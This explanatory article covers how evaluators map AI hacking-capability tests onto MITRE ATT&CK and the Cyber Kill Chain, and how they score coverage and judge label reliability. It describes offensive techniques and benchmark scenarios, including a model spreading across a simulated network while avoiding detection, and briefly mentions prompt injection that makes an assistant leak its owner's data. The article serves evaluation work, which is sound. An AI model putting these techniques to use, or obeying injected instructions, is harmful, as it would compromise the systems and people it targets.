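# Mapping AI Capability Tests onto Catalogues of Attack Techniques

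## Attack catalogues and what a coverage map is

Companies that build AI models test them for dangerous capabilities, including breaking into computers. An evaluator might give a model fifty hacking tasks and count how many it solves, but that count doesn't show which kinds of attack the tasks covered. To find out, evaluators match each task to entries in a catalogue, a published, finite list of attack methods arranged by purpose or stage. The result is a coverage map, a table or coloured matrix that shows which entries the tasks test and which they don't.

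In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) gave an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash fifty "capture the flag" challenges, exercises in which the player has to get into a prepared system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The model, long since overtaken, solved 11 of them: both of the trivial ones, 4 of 8 easy ones, 4 of 28 medium ones and 1 of 12 hard ones. Sorting the results by difficulty gives a fair idea of how good the model was at these challenges, but doesn't show what they covered. Another suite with the same mix of easy and hard could consist of fifty website flaws, and a third could range from researching a company's staff to stealing its files. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that tests of AI models pay much attention to exploiting software flaws and often overlook other phases of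 an attack, such as gathering information on the target, evading detection and keeping access once inside. To reach that conclusion they needed a list of attack phases to check the tests against, and they used two, the Cyber Kill Chain and MITRE ATT&CK.

### The Cyber Kill Chain

A kill chain is a model of an attack as a fixed sequence of stages. The term comes from the American military, whose targeting doctrine runs through find, fix, track, target, engage and assess, and which speaks of a chain because a failure at any one step interrupts the whole process. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, carried the idea over to computer intrusions. They worked at the defence company Lockheed Martin and drew on intrusions that its own response team had observed between 2004 and 2010. Their Cyber Kill Chain has seven stages:

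1. Reconnaissance: the attacker researches and selects targets, for example by collecting email addresses from conference websites.
2. Weaponization: the attacker combines a program for remote control with an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) and packs both into something deliverable, often a PDF or an Office document.
3. Delivery: the attacker gets the package to the target, most often by email attachment, website or USB stick.
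4. Exploitation: the attacker's code runs on the victim's machine, through a flaw in the software or because the user fell for a trick.
5. Installation: the attacker puts a backdoor on the machine so as to be able to stay.
6. Command and control: the machine contacts a server that the attacker runs, and from then on the attacker can operate it by hand.
7. Actions on objectives: the attacker does what the intrusion was for, which is usually stealing data and sometimes damaging it or moving on to other machines.

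The model was a tool for defenders. An attacker has to get through all seven stages, so a defender who blocks any one of them stops that attempt. Hutchins and colleagues drew a grid with the stages down the side and six kinds of defensive action across the top (detect, deny, disrupt, degrade, deceive, destroy), and filled 22 of the 42 cells with tools that do the job. In another grid they followed one attacker through three attempts in seven months and marked whether the defenders could block the attempt at each stage, could only detect it, or had nothing in place. The attacker came back in March with the same exploit as in December but packaged and delivered it differently, and the defences that had worked at those two stages in December no longer did.

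These grids would be simple coverage maps if test tasks replaced the defensive tools, but the reasoning behind them transfers less easily. Although a defender can be content with a strong defence at one stage, a model's failure at one stage does not show that the model is harmless. A human attacker may be able to complete that stage, such as sending the email, and need the model only for the rest.

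### MITRE ATT&CK

With only seven stages, most of a typical hacking suite could fall under "exploitation", and the evaluator would then learn nothing new from the map. Strom, Applebaum and colleagues (2018) make much the same point about defenders in *MITRE ATT&CK*, where they write that a kill chain helps with understanding an attacker's broad goals but does not convey the individual actions. Exploit databases have the opposite problem, since they list thousands of specific flaws but include little about when or why anyone would use them. ATT&CK, the catalogue that Strom and colleagues maintained at the American research organisation MITRE, has a level of detail between the two.

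ATT&CK has four levels. A tactic is the attacker's immediate purpose, and each tactic is a column in the ATT&CK matrix. A technique is a general method of achieving that purpose, and a sub-technique is a narrower variant of the method. A procedure is a specific way someone has carried out a technique or sub-technique, with particular tools and commands.

| Level | What it describes | Example |
|---|---|---|
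| Tactic | Why the attacker acts | Discovery (TA0007): learning about the system |
| Technique | How, in general | System Network Configuration Discovery (T1016) |
| Sub-technique | How, more narrowly | Internet Connection Discovery (T1016.001) |
| Procedure | What one attacker did | The group HAFNIUM sent a "ping" to Google's website from a machine it had broken into |

Network administrators routinely ping other computers, which means sending a short message that requests a reply. Intruders do the same to check whether a machine they have broken into can reach the server they plan to control it from. MITRE's *System Network Configuration Discovery* (2021) lists 26 procedures under this one sub-technique. For example, the group Turla traced the route that messages took across the network, and the malicious program QakBot could measure the machine's download speed. MITRE adds that defenders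 cannot easily prevent any of this, since it only abuses ordinary system features.

They can watch for it, and they label their detection rules with the same numbers. The security company Elastic publishes a rule, *Discovery of Internet Capabilities via Built-in Tools*, which looks for three standard Windows utilities contacting another machine and is labelled TA0007, T1016 and T1016.001. A ping like HAFNIUM's would trigger this rule. DarkTortilla, another program on MITRE's list, checks the connection by requesting a web page, which the rule would miss even though the technique has the same label.

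A technique can belong to several tactics, so the levels do not nest as neatly as the table suggests. Each sub-technique has only one parent technique, and some techniques have no sub-techniques. An action's purpose determines its tactic. Strom and colleagues give the example of an intruder who deletes files. Deleting them to destroy the victim's data belongs under Impact, while deleting them to cover the intruder's tracks belongs under the tactic then called Defense Evasion. A single procedure can also involve several techniques, so one task in a test suite may fill more than one cell of the map.

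The tactics have no fixed order either. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* contrasts this with the Cyber Kill Chain and explains that an attacker's immediate goals change during an operation, and that a given intrusion may not involve every tactic. A task in which the model starts inside a network and must find a password therefore has an obvious place in ATT&CK. In the kill chain, it has to go in the seventh stage with nearly everything else that happens after a break-in.

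#### Size and version

The figures here are from version 20 of ATT&CK, which MITRE released on 13 October 2026. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for that month lists 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques in the Enterprise matrix, which covers company networks and cloud services. The matrices for mobile devices (12 tactics, 78 techniques, 47 sub-techniques) and industrial control systems (12 tactics, 78 techniques, 26 sub-techniques) are smaller. Evaluators who say "ATT&CK coverage" without naming a matrix usually mean Enterprise.

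MITRE puts two tactics before the break-in, Reconnaissance and Resource Development (preparing accounts, servers and tools). Initial Access is the break-in itself. The others are Execution, Persistence, Privilege Escalation, Stealth, Defense Impairment, Credential Access, Discovery, Lateral Movement (going from one machine to the next), Collection, Command and Control, Exfiltration (getting the data out) and Impact.

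A suite of fifty tasks would cover 50 of the 227 techniques, or 22%, if each task exercised one technique and no two tasks exercised the same one. Suites with longer tasks can cover more techniques, and suites whose tasks resemble each other cover fewer. Any such percentage needs a version number, because MITRE revises the catalogue about twice a year. In April 2026, for example, it split Defense Evasion into Stealth and Defense Impairment (MITRE, *Updates*, 2026).

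#### Where the entries come from, and for whom

ATT&CK records what attackers have done, drawing mainly on public reports of real intrusions. Version 20 links the Enterprise entries to 178 named groups and 57 campaigns. MITRE also includes some new techniques from published research by people who attack systems to improve them, if the techniques are close to what intruders already do. Strom and colleagues explain that relying on real incidents keeps out theoretical techniques that attackers are unlikely to try because they are too difficult or not useful enough. They also concede that victims never publicly report the vast majority of the incidents they discover. MITRE allows for this by giving some weight to unpublished evidence from contributors.

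MITRE built the ATT&CK catalogue for defenders. In 2010 it set up a research environment called FMX inside its own corporate network, where one team imitated known attackers and another tried to catch them. The two teams needed a common list of behaviours, and in September 2013 MITRE produced the first ATT&CK model for them. MITRE measured success in FMX by how well the defenders detected documented adversary behaviour. When MITRE published the catalogue in May 2015, it had 96 techniques under 9 tactics. Companies have since used it to look for gaps in their monitoring and to compare security products before buying them.

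Strom and colleagues chose ATT&CK's level of detail so that each action could be related to ways of detecting or stopping it. They did not try to make the techniques equally difficult or harmful. Of the 227 techniques, System Network Configuration Discovery can be performed with a single command that any office technician knows, while Exploit Public-Facing Application, which means breaking in through a flaw in a website or some other exposed program, may take an expert weeks. An evaluator who scores an AI model by counting cells gives the two the same weight.

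Fifty tasks about fifty different website flaws could also all fall under one broad technique, Exploit Public-Facing Application, and fill only one cell. Strom and colleagues warn that ATT&CK is not an exhaustive list of ways to attack software, and they point readers who want one to two other MITRE catalogues, CAPEC for attack patterns and CWE for types of software weakness. For a suite made up mainly of software flaws, CWE would probably give a more informative map.

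### Coverage maps and their uses

Before choosing a catalogue, an evaluator must decide whether the AI is the attacker's tool or target. In an attack with AI, someone uses a model to do harm elsewhere, as when a fraudster has it write convincing emails or an intruder has it search a stolen archive. ATT&CK and the kill chain cover such attacks on computers, and pathway taxonomies, which divide the route to a biological weapon into stages and kinds of work, cover them in biology. In an attack on AI, the target is the model or the system around it, as when someone hides instructions in a document so that an AI assistant reading it gives away its owner's data. MITRE keeps a separate catalogue for these attacks, ATLAS, whose purpose according to MITRE CTID's *Blog Posts* is the defence of AI-enabled systems. The two kinds of attack need different tests, since measuring how well a model writes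 malicious code doesn't show how easily a stranger could hijack it. The catalogues may overlap a little. Version 20 of ATT&CK includes a campaign in which attackers used AI to help them breach Mexican government infrastructure, which is an attack with AI, but its new Enterprise techniques include some that MITRE calls "AI-focused" as well as others it calls "AI-enabled".

A coverage map consists of a stated version of a catalogue, a test suite, and someone's decision about which tasks exercise which entries. Defenders have long made similar maps, usually called heatmaps, by colouring in the ATT&CK techniques they can detect, with mixed results. Strom and colleagues caution that ATT&CK is not a checklist. They say it is unrealistic to cover every technique, or even every procedure for a single technique, because nobody knows all the procedures in advance. They also ask what an organisation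 means by "covered". It might mean collecting the relevant data, raising an alarm, or having staged an attack to test the alarm. AI evaluators face a similar question, because a task can involve a technique only incidentally or depend on it entirely.

Evaluators commonly use coverage maps in three ways. The first is to design tests. The evaluator starts from the catalogue, decides which entries matter, and then writes or collects tasks for them. Rodriguez and colleagues did this by choosing challenges for the stages of an attack that take attackers the most time or skill, because they reasoned that AI would have the most effect by making those stages faster or easier. The blanks in a map made this way should be deliberate, and a reader can ask the designers to justify them.

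Another use is to audit existing tests. An auditor takes a finished suite, often one written with no catalogue in mind, assigns each task to a catalogue entry, and looks for entries with no tasks. Industry users of ATT&CK call the equivalent exercise a defensive gap assessment, and they use the gaps to decide where to spend money next. The gaps an audit finds are mostly accidental. Challenge writers tend to produce hacking tasks that are fun to solve and easy to mark automatically, which tends to leave out tasks such as guessing who in a company is likely to open an attachment.

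Evaluators also compare the map of their tests with a second map, which shows what attackers have done with AI. Rodriguez and colleagues drew on more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and sorted examples by kill chain stage. Their examples include researching a target's staff and infrastructure under reconnaissance, polishing fraudulent business emails under delivery and exploitation, and looking for sensitive documents in large stores of data under the last stage. The most pressing gaps are entries that attackers use but no task tests. Entries that are empty on both maps are less urgent.

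In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) did the same kind of sorting in more detail, mapping a year of attacks investigated by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, onto ATT&CK techniques. They say their results challenge several traditional assumptions, including that the breadth of techniques an attacker uses is a good measure of the risk that attacker poses. If breadth is a poor measure of the risk from human attackers, evaluators have some reason to be careful about judging a model's risk by the number of cells its successes fill.

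## How a coverage map is built and scored

To build a coverage map, an evaluator picks a catalogue and a level of detail, decides what counts as exercising an entry, labels the tasks and adds up the labels. Each of these choices changes the score. The example below is invented, and its catalogue is far smaller than any real one so that the effects are easy to follow. The catalogue has three tactics with four techniques each, and the suite has ten tasks, each exercising exactly one technique.

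| Tactic | Tasks on technique 1 | Technique 2 | Technique 3 | Technique 4 | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The tasks exercise six of the twelve techniques, so technique coverage, the share of techniques that at least one task exercises, is 50%.

### The catalogue and its version

The catalogue should match the systems that the tasks imitate. *CritBench* (2026) tests language models on the equipment that runs electricity substations, and it maps its 81 tasks onto the ATT&CK matrix for industrial control systems. That matrix is about a third the size of the Enterprise matrix, so exercising twenty techniques gives a score of 26% on it, compared with 9% on Enterprise.

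A new edition of a catalogue can also change the score, even when the tests stay the same. If a new edition of the invented catalogue splits one untested technique into three, the total rises to 14 techniques and coverage falls from 6/12 to 6/14, or 43%. If it instead splits technique A1 into three, and one of A1's three tasks falls under each new entry, coverage rises to 8/14, or 57%.

Version 20 of ATT&CK has only five more techniques than version 19.1, so the additions barely change most scores. Revoked identifiers cause more problems. In *Mapping CVEs to MITRE ATT&CK Techniques*, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026) merged two sets of labels that expert analysts had assigned under different releases. The same behaviour could appear in one set as T1562, which MITRE has since revoked, and in the other under its replacement, and so be counted as two techniques. To prevent this, they converted every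 old identifier to a single version by following the "revoked-by" links in ATT&CK's data files. Comparing maps from different years requires the same conversion.

Evaluators may also leave out entries that cannot apply, such as cloud techniques when every task runs on a single Linux machine. This is reasonable, but it shrinks the denominator. Excluding two of the untested techniques in the example would raise coverage to 6/10, or 60%, so the map should list its exclusions.

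### Tactic, technique or sub-technique

Scores are usually lower at finer levels. Das, Banik and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Cyber Threat Intelligence Dataset Using STIX 2.1 Entities*, labelled the attacker behaviour in 150 published reports with version 19.1 of ATT&CK. Coverage is counted the same way for reports as for tests. The labels include all 15 tactics (100%), 123 of 222 techniques (55%) and 146 of 475 sub-techniques (31%). The evaluator also has to state whether each sub-technique label counts towards its parent technique, because this could raise the figure for techniques.

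Some published labels do not keep to one level. Huang, Dave and colleagues (2025), in *From Capabilities to Performance*, tested language models on hacking tasks and mapped the tasks to seven "MITRE ATT&CK tactics". Only one of the seven, Reconnaissance, is an ATT&CK tactic. Others, such as Web Exploitation and Active Directory Attacks, describe the target, and man-in-the-middle attacks are an ATT&CK technique. Dividing seven by the 14 tactics that ATT&CK had at the time would give a tactic coverage of 50%, which these labels do not support.

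*LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) makes the opposite mistake, describing its 100 prompts as covering eight "techniques" that are actually tactics. Eight was more than half of the matrix's tactics at the time, but would have been about 4% of its techniques. MITRE has since split one of the eight, Defense Evasion, into two tactics, so updating the count to version 20 requires rereading the prompts.

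### What counts as exercising an entry

Suppose a task starts the model on one machine and requires it to retrieve a file from another. The model might find a password in a settings file, guess a password, or break in through a software flaw. These are three different techniques in ATT&CK, so whoever builds the map has to decide how many cells the task fills.

If the evaluator counts only techniques that the task requires, none of the three count, because each has an alternative. If the evaluator counts every technique the task permits, all three do. A third rule is to count the techniques that the model was seen using, which would usually be one or two. For any given suite, the map of permitted techniques is always at least as full as the map of required ones. But permitting a technique is weak evidence that the model was tested on it, since a model that always guesses the password has never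 tried the other two routes.

An observed map describes one model's runs as well as the suite. Two models can fill different cells on the same ten tasks, and a weak model that gives up early fills few. Evaluators who want to describe only the suite should therefore use the required or permitted techniques, and can add the observed ones separately for each model.

Someone also has to read the transcripts, which can be very long, to learn what the model did. *PentestJudge* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2025) gave this job to other language models, which answered yes-or-no questions about a hacking agent's actions. The best judge reached an F1 score of 0.83 against human experts. F1 combines precision (the share of the judge's positive answers that are right) with recall (the share of actual positives that it finds), and is high only if both are.

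A coverage map also needs a rule for counting partial matches. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026) audited three benchmarks for attacks on language models and found that they covered 6 of the 24 cells in its own grid (25%). Excluding partly covered cells lowered the count to 4 (17%).

### Who assigns the labels

Expert labellers usually start with the attacker's purpose. Das and colleagues first identified the tactic, then looked for the most specific technique or sub-technique that the evidence supported, and used the parent technique if the evidence was too thin for a sub-technique. Labelling a hacking task this way requires reading the reference solution as well as the task description, since a description like "retrieve the file" could fit dozens of entries.

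Even careful experts disagree about which techniques a report describes. Ryan, Noor and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Open-Source LLMs for Multi-Label ATT&CK Technique Classification on CTI Reports*, had two people label 2,076 sentences from 83 incident reports. The two compared a sample, redid 981 sentences on which agreement was low, compared again and settled the remaining disputes in a meeting. Their agreement averaged 0.68 on Cohen's kappa, a measure that is 0 when two people agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. For 49 of the 114 techniques, agreement did not exceed the study's threshold of 0.7.

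Das and colleagues found a similar level of agreement, 0.67, when two researchers checked 147 existing ATT&CK labels. After discussing their disagreements, they changed or dropped 34 of the labels (23%). An evaluator who relies on one person's unchecked labels should probably expect errors on that scale.

Benchmark developers know best how they meant each task to be solved. They may know the catalogue less well, as the seven "tactics" above suggest. A broad map also makes their benchmark look better. A second labeller with no stake in the result is an easy safeguard.

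Deriving the labels from existing databases saves work but can greatly overstate coverage. Many hacking tasks use a publicly recorded software flaw, and public tables link such flaws to types of weakness (CWE), those types to attack patterns (CAPEC), and those patterns to ATT&CK techniques. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy followed these links for 39,156 flaws recorded in 2024. Flaws that received any label had a median of 8 techniques each, and 19% of all the flaws received 20 or more. One cross-site scripting flaw, which lets an attacker run code in a visitor's browser, was linked to 48 attack patterns and through them to unrelated techniques for disguising files. Ten tasks labelled this way could fill as many as 80 cells when they exercise only ten or twenty.

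### How reliable automatic labels are

Language models can label thousands of items in a day. Most of the evidence on their accuracy comes from tests on threat reports, which are security companies' written descriptions of attacks. Researchers ask a model which techniques a report describes and compare its answer with experts' labels.

In *ARBITRA*, Jin and Shin (2026) used GPT-5.5 to label reports with attack techniques. On 31 reports from the TRAM2 dataset, the model found 56% of the techniques, but only 34% of the labels it assigned were right, for an F1 of 0.41. On 34 reports from the AnnoCTR dataset, its F1 for techniques was 0.64. They also built a system in which three specially trained models propose labels, then generate arguments for and against each label that not all three proposed. This system raised F1 to 0.65 on TRAM2 but reached only 0.55 on AnnoCTR, below GPT-5.5 alone. In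 the AnnoCTR test reports, 15.5% of the techniques had never appeared in the training data.

Rare techniques are a problem for any trained labeller, and TRAM2 includes only 50 common ones. In *CTI2TTP* (2026), experts labelled 150 reports with 125 techniques, 66 of which occur fewer than five times. GPT-4o, a much older model, reached an F1 of 0.59 on these reports when it had to verify its own answers.

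Single sentences are harder still, because they lack context. Ryan and colleagues asked seven open models to choose from 211 techniques for each sentence, and the best F1 was 0.22. A model that could look up ATT&CK's definitions reached 0.32. Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters assigned too many labels, about nine in ten of them wrong, while the smaller of two GPT-OSS models found at most 4% of the techniques. Some mistakes came from single words. When a report said an intruder had "staged" ransomware on each machine, one model chose Data Staged, which covers gathering data before stealing it, instead of the technique for bringing tools into a network.

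Labels based on what happened on a machine are better, at least with a strong model. In *A Graph-Based Approach for Mapping Kernel-Level Telemetry to MITRE ATT&CK*, Lupinacci, Blefari and colleagues (2026) ran 347 small attack scripts on Linux, each written to perform one known technique. They condensed the system's logs into a graph of the commands that had run and asked language models for their five best guesses. Claude Sonnet 5's guesses included the right technique in 91% of cases and the right sub-technique in 75%. The best model they ran on their own machines scored 67% and 46%. Allowing five guesses is a lenient test, however, because a coverage map has to commit to particular cells. Models also sometimes gave the right name with the wrong ID number, and supplying the official list of names and numbers improved the results of every local model.

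None of these studies labelled hacking tasks. Tasks often come with a reference solution that lists the commands, which may make them easier to label than a news-like report. Still, a rough calculation shows how such error rates could affect a map. Suppose a suite exercises 30 of the 227 techniques (13%) and a labeller has GPT-5.5's precision and recall on TRAM2. It would mark about 50 techniques (22%), of which only 17 would be right. With the precision and recall of Jin and Shin's system, it would mark about 26, of which 19 would be right. That total is close to the true 30, but 7 of the marked techniques would be wrong and 11 of the exercised ones would be missing.

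Tactic labels are wrong less often than technique labels, because many wrong techniques belong to the right tactic. In *Beyond Single Reports*, Haque, Hamer and colleagues (2026) compared 29 labelling methods on 90 reports about three large attack campaigns. Of the 65 wrong labels from the method they judged best, 38 shared a tactic with the nearest correct technique. *SoK* (2025), a survey of research on decoy systems that record intruders' behaviour, describes a similar difference. One specialised model labelled commands with tactics at over 90% accuracy, while GPT-4 labelled logs with techniques at 72%, although on different data.

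Measured accuracy also depends on how the researchers test it. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy found that a large Qwen model's labels for software flaws had an F1 of 0.47 against expert labels on a sample of 30, but 0.39 on the full set of 121. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026) examines a benchmark that searches everything models write for the correct technique numbers, although its prompts never request them. This scoring rule doesn't penalize wrong numbers, and it gives no credit for a sub-technique of the right technique. Scoring the same outputs on the techniques that the models had attached to their final detection rules raised the scores of three GPT-5.6 models by 0.23 to 0.36.

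Models seem more useful for checking labels than for assigning them. When Das and colleagues asked a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters whether existing ATT&CK labels were correct, it agreed with the settled expert answers at a kappa of 0.80. Most of those labels were already correct, which makes this task easier than choosing among hundreds of techniques. In *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, Claude Opus 4.6 reclassified 200 attacks and agreed with the original labels in 94.5% of cases, but only on the rows of a small grid. For a map of a few hundred tasks, it makes sense for experts to assign the labels and for a model to flag doubtful ones.

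### From labels to scores

The usual way to combine labels is to take their union, so a technique counts as exercised if any task has its label. Haque and colleagues combined labels from several reports on the same campaign this way, and their best F1 scores were 0.79 for one campaign and 0.55 for another. One wrong label is enough to mark a technique as exercised, but a missed label can be offset if another task that uses the technique is labelled correctly.

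In the formulas below, n(t) is the number of tasks that exercise technique t, N is the number of techniques in the catalogue, and w(t) is the weight of technique t. The weights add up to 1.

| Score | Formula | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Tactic coverage | tactics with at least one task ÷ all tactics | 3/3 = 100% |
| Technique coverage | techniques with n(t) ≥ 1 ÷ N | 6/12 = 50% |
| Coverage with at least k tasks | techniques with n(t) ≥ k ÷ N | for k = 2: 3/12 = 25% |
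| Weighted coverage | sum of w(t) over techniques with n(t) ≥ 1 | 42.5% |
| Task share of a tactic | tasks under that tactic ÷ all tasks | A 60%, B 30%, C 10% |

Tactic coverage is the most favorable score here because a single task is enough to cover all of tactic C. Requiring at least two tasks per technique halves technique coverage, but it prevents a single wrong label from filling a cell. It also means the evaluator doesn't have to judge a model's skill at a technique from one task, which the model may solve by luck or fail for an unrelated reason. Near-copies of the same task defeat the purpose of this rule, so the evaluator should count them as one task.

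For weighted coverage, suppose 20% of attackers' recorded actions fall under tactic A, 30% under B and 50% under C, spread evenly over the four techniques in each. Each technique then has a weight of 5% in A, 7.5% in B or 12.5% in C. The suite tests three techniques in A, two in B and one in C, so its weighted coverage is 15 + 15 + 12.5 = 42.5%. The weights can also guide where to add tests. A task for an untested technique in C would add 12.5 percentage points, compared with 5 for the untested technique in A.

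Real frequencies are far more uneven. In the incident reports that Ryan and colleagues labelled, the ten most common techniques make up about half of the labels, and Command and Scripting Interpreter alone makes up 11%. A suite that covered only those ten would have 5% technique coverage (10 of 211) but about 50% weighted coverage. Frequency does not measure harm, and the weights depend on which intrusions people investigated and reported. An evaluator worried about rare but disastrous attacks would need different weights.

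Task share does not measure coverage. Ten more tasks on technique A1 would raise tactic A's share from 60% to 80% without changing any coverage score in the table. Shares can also add up to more than 100% when one task has labels from several tactics, unless the evaluator splits that task's count among them.

### Adding the results

Everything so far describes the tests and does not depend on the model's results. Those results belong in a second layer. For each technique with at least one task, the success rate is the number of solved tasks divided by n(t). A technique without tasks has no success rate, and colouring it like a failure would present missing evidence as evidence of safety.

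In the invented example, suppose one model solves all three tasks on A1 and one of the two on B1. It has solved four of the ten tasks and succeeded at two of the twelve techniques. Another model solves one task each on A1, A2, B1 and C1, so it has also solved four tasks but succeeded at four techniques. Technique coverage is 50% for both because they took the same tests.

The difference matters most on observed maps, where a failed attempt can fill a cell. In the tests by Huang and colleagues, older versions of GPT-4, Claude and Gemini, among others, never succeeded at a man-in-the-middle attack. Some used the technique, sending out false network addresses to divert traffic, but failed because the networks had fixed address tables. Automatic labels do not show whether an attempt failed. Lupinacci and colleagues ran 347 attack scripts, of which 181 failed to finish, for example because a program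 was missing. The models recognised the technique almost as well in those scripts as in the successful ones.

When a task involves several techniques, a failure does not show which one the model could not carry out. Huang and colleagues therefore split their tasks into subtasks and reported the share that each model completed. If a model finds a password but then cannot get into a machine, an evaluator can use the subtask results to record a success for the first step and a failure for the second.

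## Designing hacking tests from a catalogue

Writing a good hacking task for each of ATT&CK's 227 Enterprise techniques would take a team of experts a long time, so designers who start from the catalogue have to choose which ones to test. Some write at least one task for every tactic. Others work out which parts of an attack take the most time and money, and write tasks for those.

### Spreading tasks across the tactics

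Anurin, Ng and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)*, wrote 15 hacking challenges, each for one technique or sub-technique in version 15.1 of ATT&CK, which had 14 tactics, 202 techniques and 435 sub-techniques. To decide what to build, a cybersecurity expert rated the entries for priority, from not worth implementing to strong candidate, and for how hard they are to simulate. The easiest entries need no simulated traffic or people, the next group needs a simulated network or hardware, and the hardest need simulated human behaviour and would probably raise legal problems.

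The 15 resulting challenges are small, varied capture-the-flag exercises. In one, the model searches a very long command history for the administrator's password. In others, it takes over a connection someone left open to another machine, defaces a website, or downloads a large file over a slow connection.

Favouring techniques that are easy to simulate has a drawback, as 3CB's Initial Access challenge shows. The challenge tests spearphishing, which normally means tricking a particular person with a tailored email. In 3CB the target opens every link it receives, so the model has to send a working link but doesn't have to persuade anyone. In a blog post about the benchmark, Ng, Anurin and colleagues explain that they left out social manipulation because other benchmarks test it, but a coverage map would still show Initial Access as covered.

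#### Full tactic coverage, 2% of the entries

Anurin and colleagues state that their challenges cover all 14 tactics, but their table of challenges lists only 13, omitting Resource Development. This looks like a labelling error. The table lists a challenge about creating a signing key and signing a program under Defense Evasion, but it is numbered T1587 in the results, which is a Resource Development technique in ATT&CK. Inspect Evals' *Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)*, a public version of the benchmark, also lists it as a resource development task. With that correction, the suite covers every tactic.

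Anurin and colleagues' challenges cover few of ATT&CK's techniques and sub-techniques. The researchers count 14 specific techniques in the challenges and compare them with a combined total of 637 in ATT&CK.

| Level | Exercised by 3CB | In ATT&CK 15.1 | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactics | 14 | 14 | 100% |
| Techniques | 14 | 202 | 7% |
| Techniques and sub-techniques together | 14 | 637 | 2% |

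All three figures describe the same 15 challenges. The 2% slightly understates coverage, because the 637 entries count each technique and its narrower variants separately. The 7% is probably the fairest figure, and it cannot go higher for this suite. Two of the 15 challenges, the command history and a program that hides a password, fall under the same parent technique, Unsecured Credentials.

The public version covers less than the paper. Anurin and colleagues held back the four hardest challenges, partly to prevent misuse and partly to keep unseen tasks for testing later models. Inspect Evals lists 11 tasks, but two of them (computing a factorial and finding something on GitHub) match no challenge in the paper's table. The other nine cover at most nine of the 14 tactics, and none covers Execution, Persistence, Lateral Movement, Command and Control or Exfiltration. Anyone who runs this version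 and cites the paper's coverage overstates what they tested.

#### Scoring and extending the suite

Anurin and colleagues tested 14 models in 80 configurations, with at least ten runs for each challenge and prompt variation. They counted a challenge as solved if any run succeeded, reasoning that a well-funded attacker could find an even better way to prompt the model. GPT-4o's completion rate was 24.7 percentage points higher when it had to write its commands in XML rather than JSON. An evaluator who had tried only JSON might have marked some techniques as failures largely because of the command format, not because the model lacked hacking ability.

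Difficulty was also hard to predict. The designers expected the command history challenge to be very easy because the password was in plain text, but the completion rate was 3% and only GPT-4o solved it. Ng and colleagues suspect that the surrounding commands distracted the models. GPT-4o averaged 73% across the challenges. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the other leading model, averaged 75% according to the blog post but 59% according to the paper's appendix.

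On the benchmark's website, Anurin and colleagues turn the number of solved challenges into a risk label. A model that solves 13 or more has "high potential risk", and one that solves eight to 12 has "limited potential risk". Every challenge counts equally, so a different choice of 15 techniques could change a model's label.

Anurin and colleagues hope to extend the suite to all 637 entries. They estimate that one full round of the current tests costs about $500. At the same cost per challenge, a round of 637 would cost about $21,000, which is affordable. The obstacle is writing the challenges, especially for the entries that need simulated people.

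### Combining quizzes and simulations

MITRE's own framework for designing such tests, *OCCULT* (Kouremetis, Dotter and colleagues, 2025), is meant to replace all-or-nothing hacking exercises with tests that resemble real attackers' operations. Marissa Dotter complained in an August 2025 Infosecurity Magazine article, *MITRE*, that most existing benchmarks for language models were one-off tests or dealt with specific tasks.

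OCCULT describes each test along three dimensions, which Cyber Security News, in *MITRE Details New Framework OCCULT for Managing AI Security Threats*, summarises as follows:

- The capability area, which corresponds to an ATT&CK tactic such as Lateral Movement.
- The way someone uses the model: as an adviser to a human, as a partner to attack software such as MITRE's Caldera, or on its own.
- The reasoning that the test requires, such as planning, understanding the surroundings, adjusting after a failed action or applying a skill to a new task.

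The last two dimensions separate results that an ordinary coverage map would put in the same cell. For example, a model may be able to explain how intruders move between machines but fail to do it itself.

Kouremetis and colleagues built three benchmarks to demonstrate the framework. The first is a multiple-choice quiz, the Threat Actor Competency Test for LLMs (TACTL). According to Cyber Security News, its short form covers 44 ATT&CK techniques in 30 questions, and details such as usernames and network addresses change between runs so that a model cannot rely on memorised answers. DeepSeek-R1 answered all 30 correctly, compared with 60% for Mixtral 8x22B. On a longer form with 183 questions, DeepSeek-R1 scored 91.8% and GPT-4o 85.2%. The models averaged below 50% on two sub-techniques, password spraying (trying a few common passwords on many accounts) and Kerberoasting (requesting encrypted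 tickets from a Windows network and cracking them to recover passwords).

In the second benchmark, OCCULT gives a model data about an artificial Windows network and asks it for the answers that BloodHound would give. BloodHound is a specialised tool that graphs the accounts and permissions in a network and finds routes to the most powerful accounts. Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters found 52.5% of the high-value targets. It scored 35% on a harder question, which asked for the accounts open to Kerberoasting that had the most privileges.

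In the third test, the model works at a terminal in CyberLayer, MITRE's simulated network. One scenario requires it to spread from machine to machine with a standard Windows program while avoiding detection. Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters finished in 8 steps and left 32 traces that defenders could find, while Command R+ took 34 steps and left 200 traces.

The short quiz covers about three times as many ATT&CK entries as 3CB, because one question can involve several techniques and doesn't require building a network, but it measures only knowledge. The CyberLayer scenario covers very few techniques, but it shows how efficiently the model carried them out and how visible it was. Defenders would want to know both, and ATT&CK doesn't record either. Using cheap questions for breadth and expensive simulations for depth is a sensible way to spend a limited budget, provided that the map shows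 which cells are covered only by a quiz question.

### Testing whether a model will help

Meta's benchmark CyberSecEval includes requests for help with cyberattacks, which Meta based on ATT&CK. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024) reports that the benchmark's first two versions measured, among other things, whether models agree to such requests. A prompt for Persistence, for example, could ask for a way to keep a program running after the victim restarts the computer. The model replies in free text, and another language model grades the reply.

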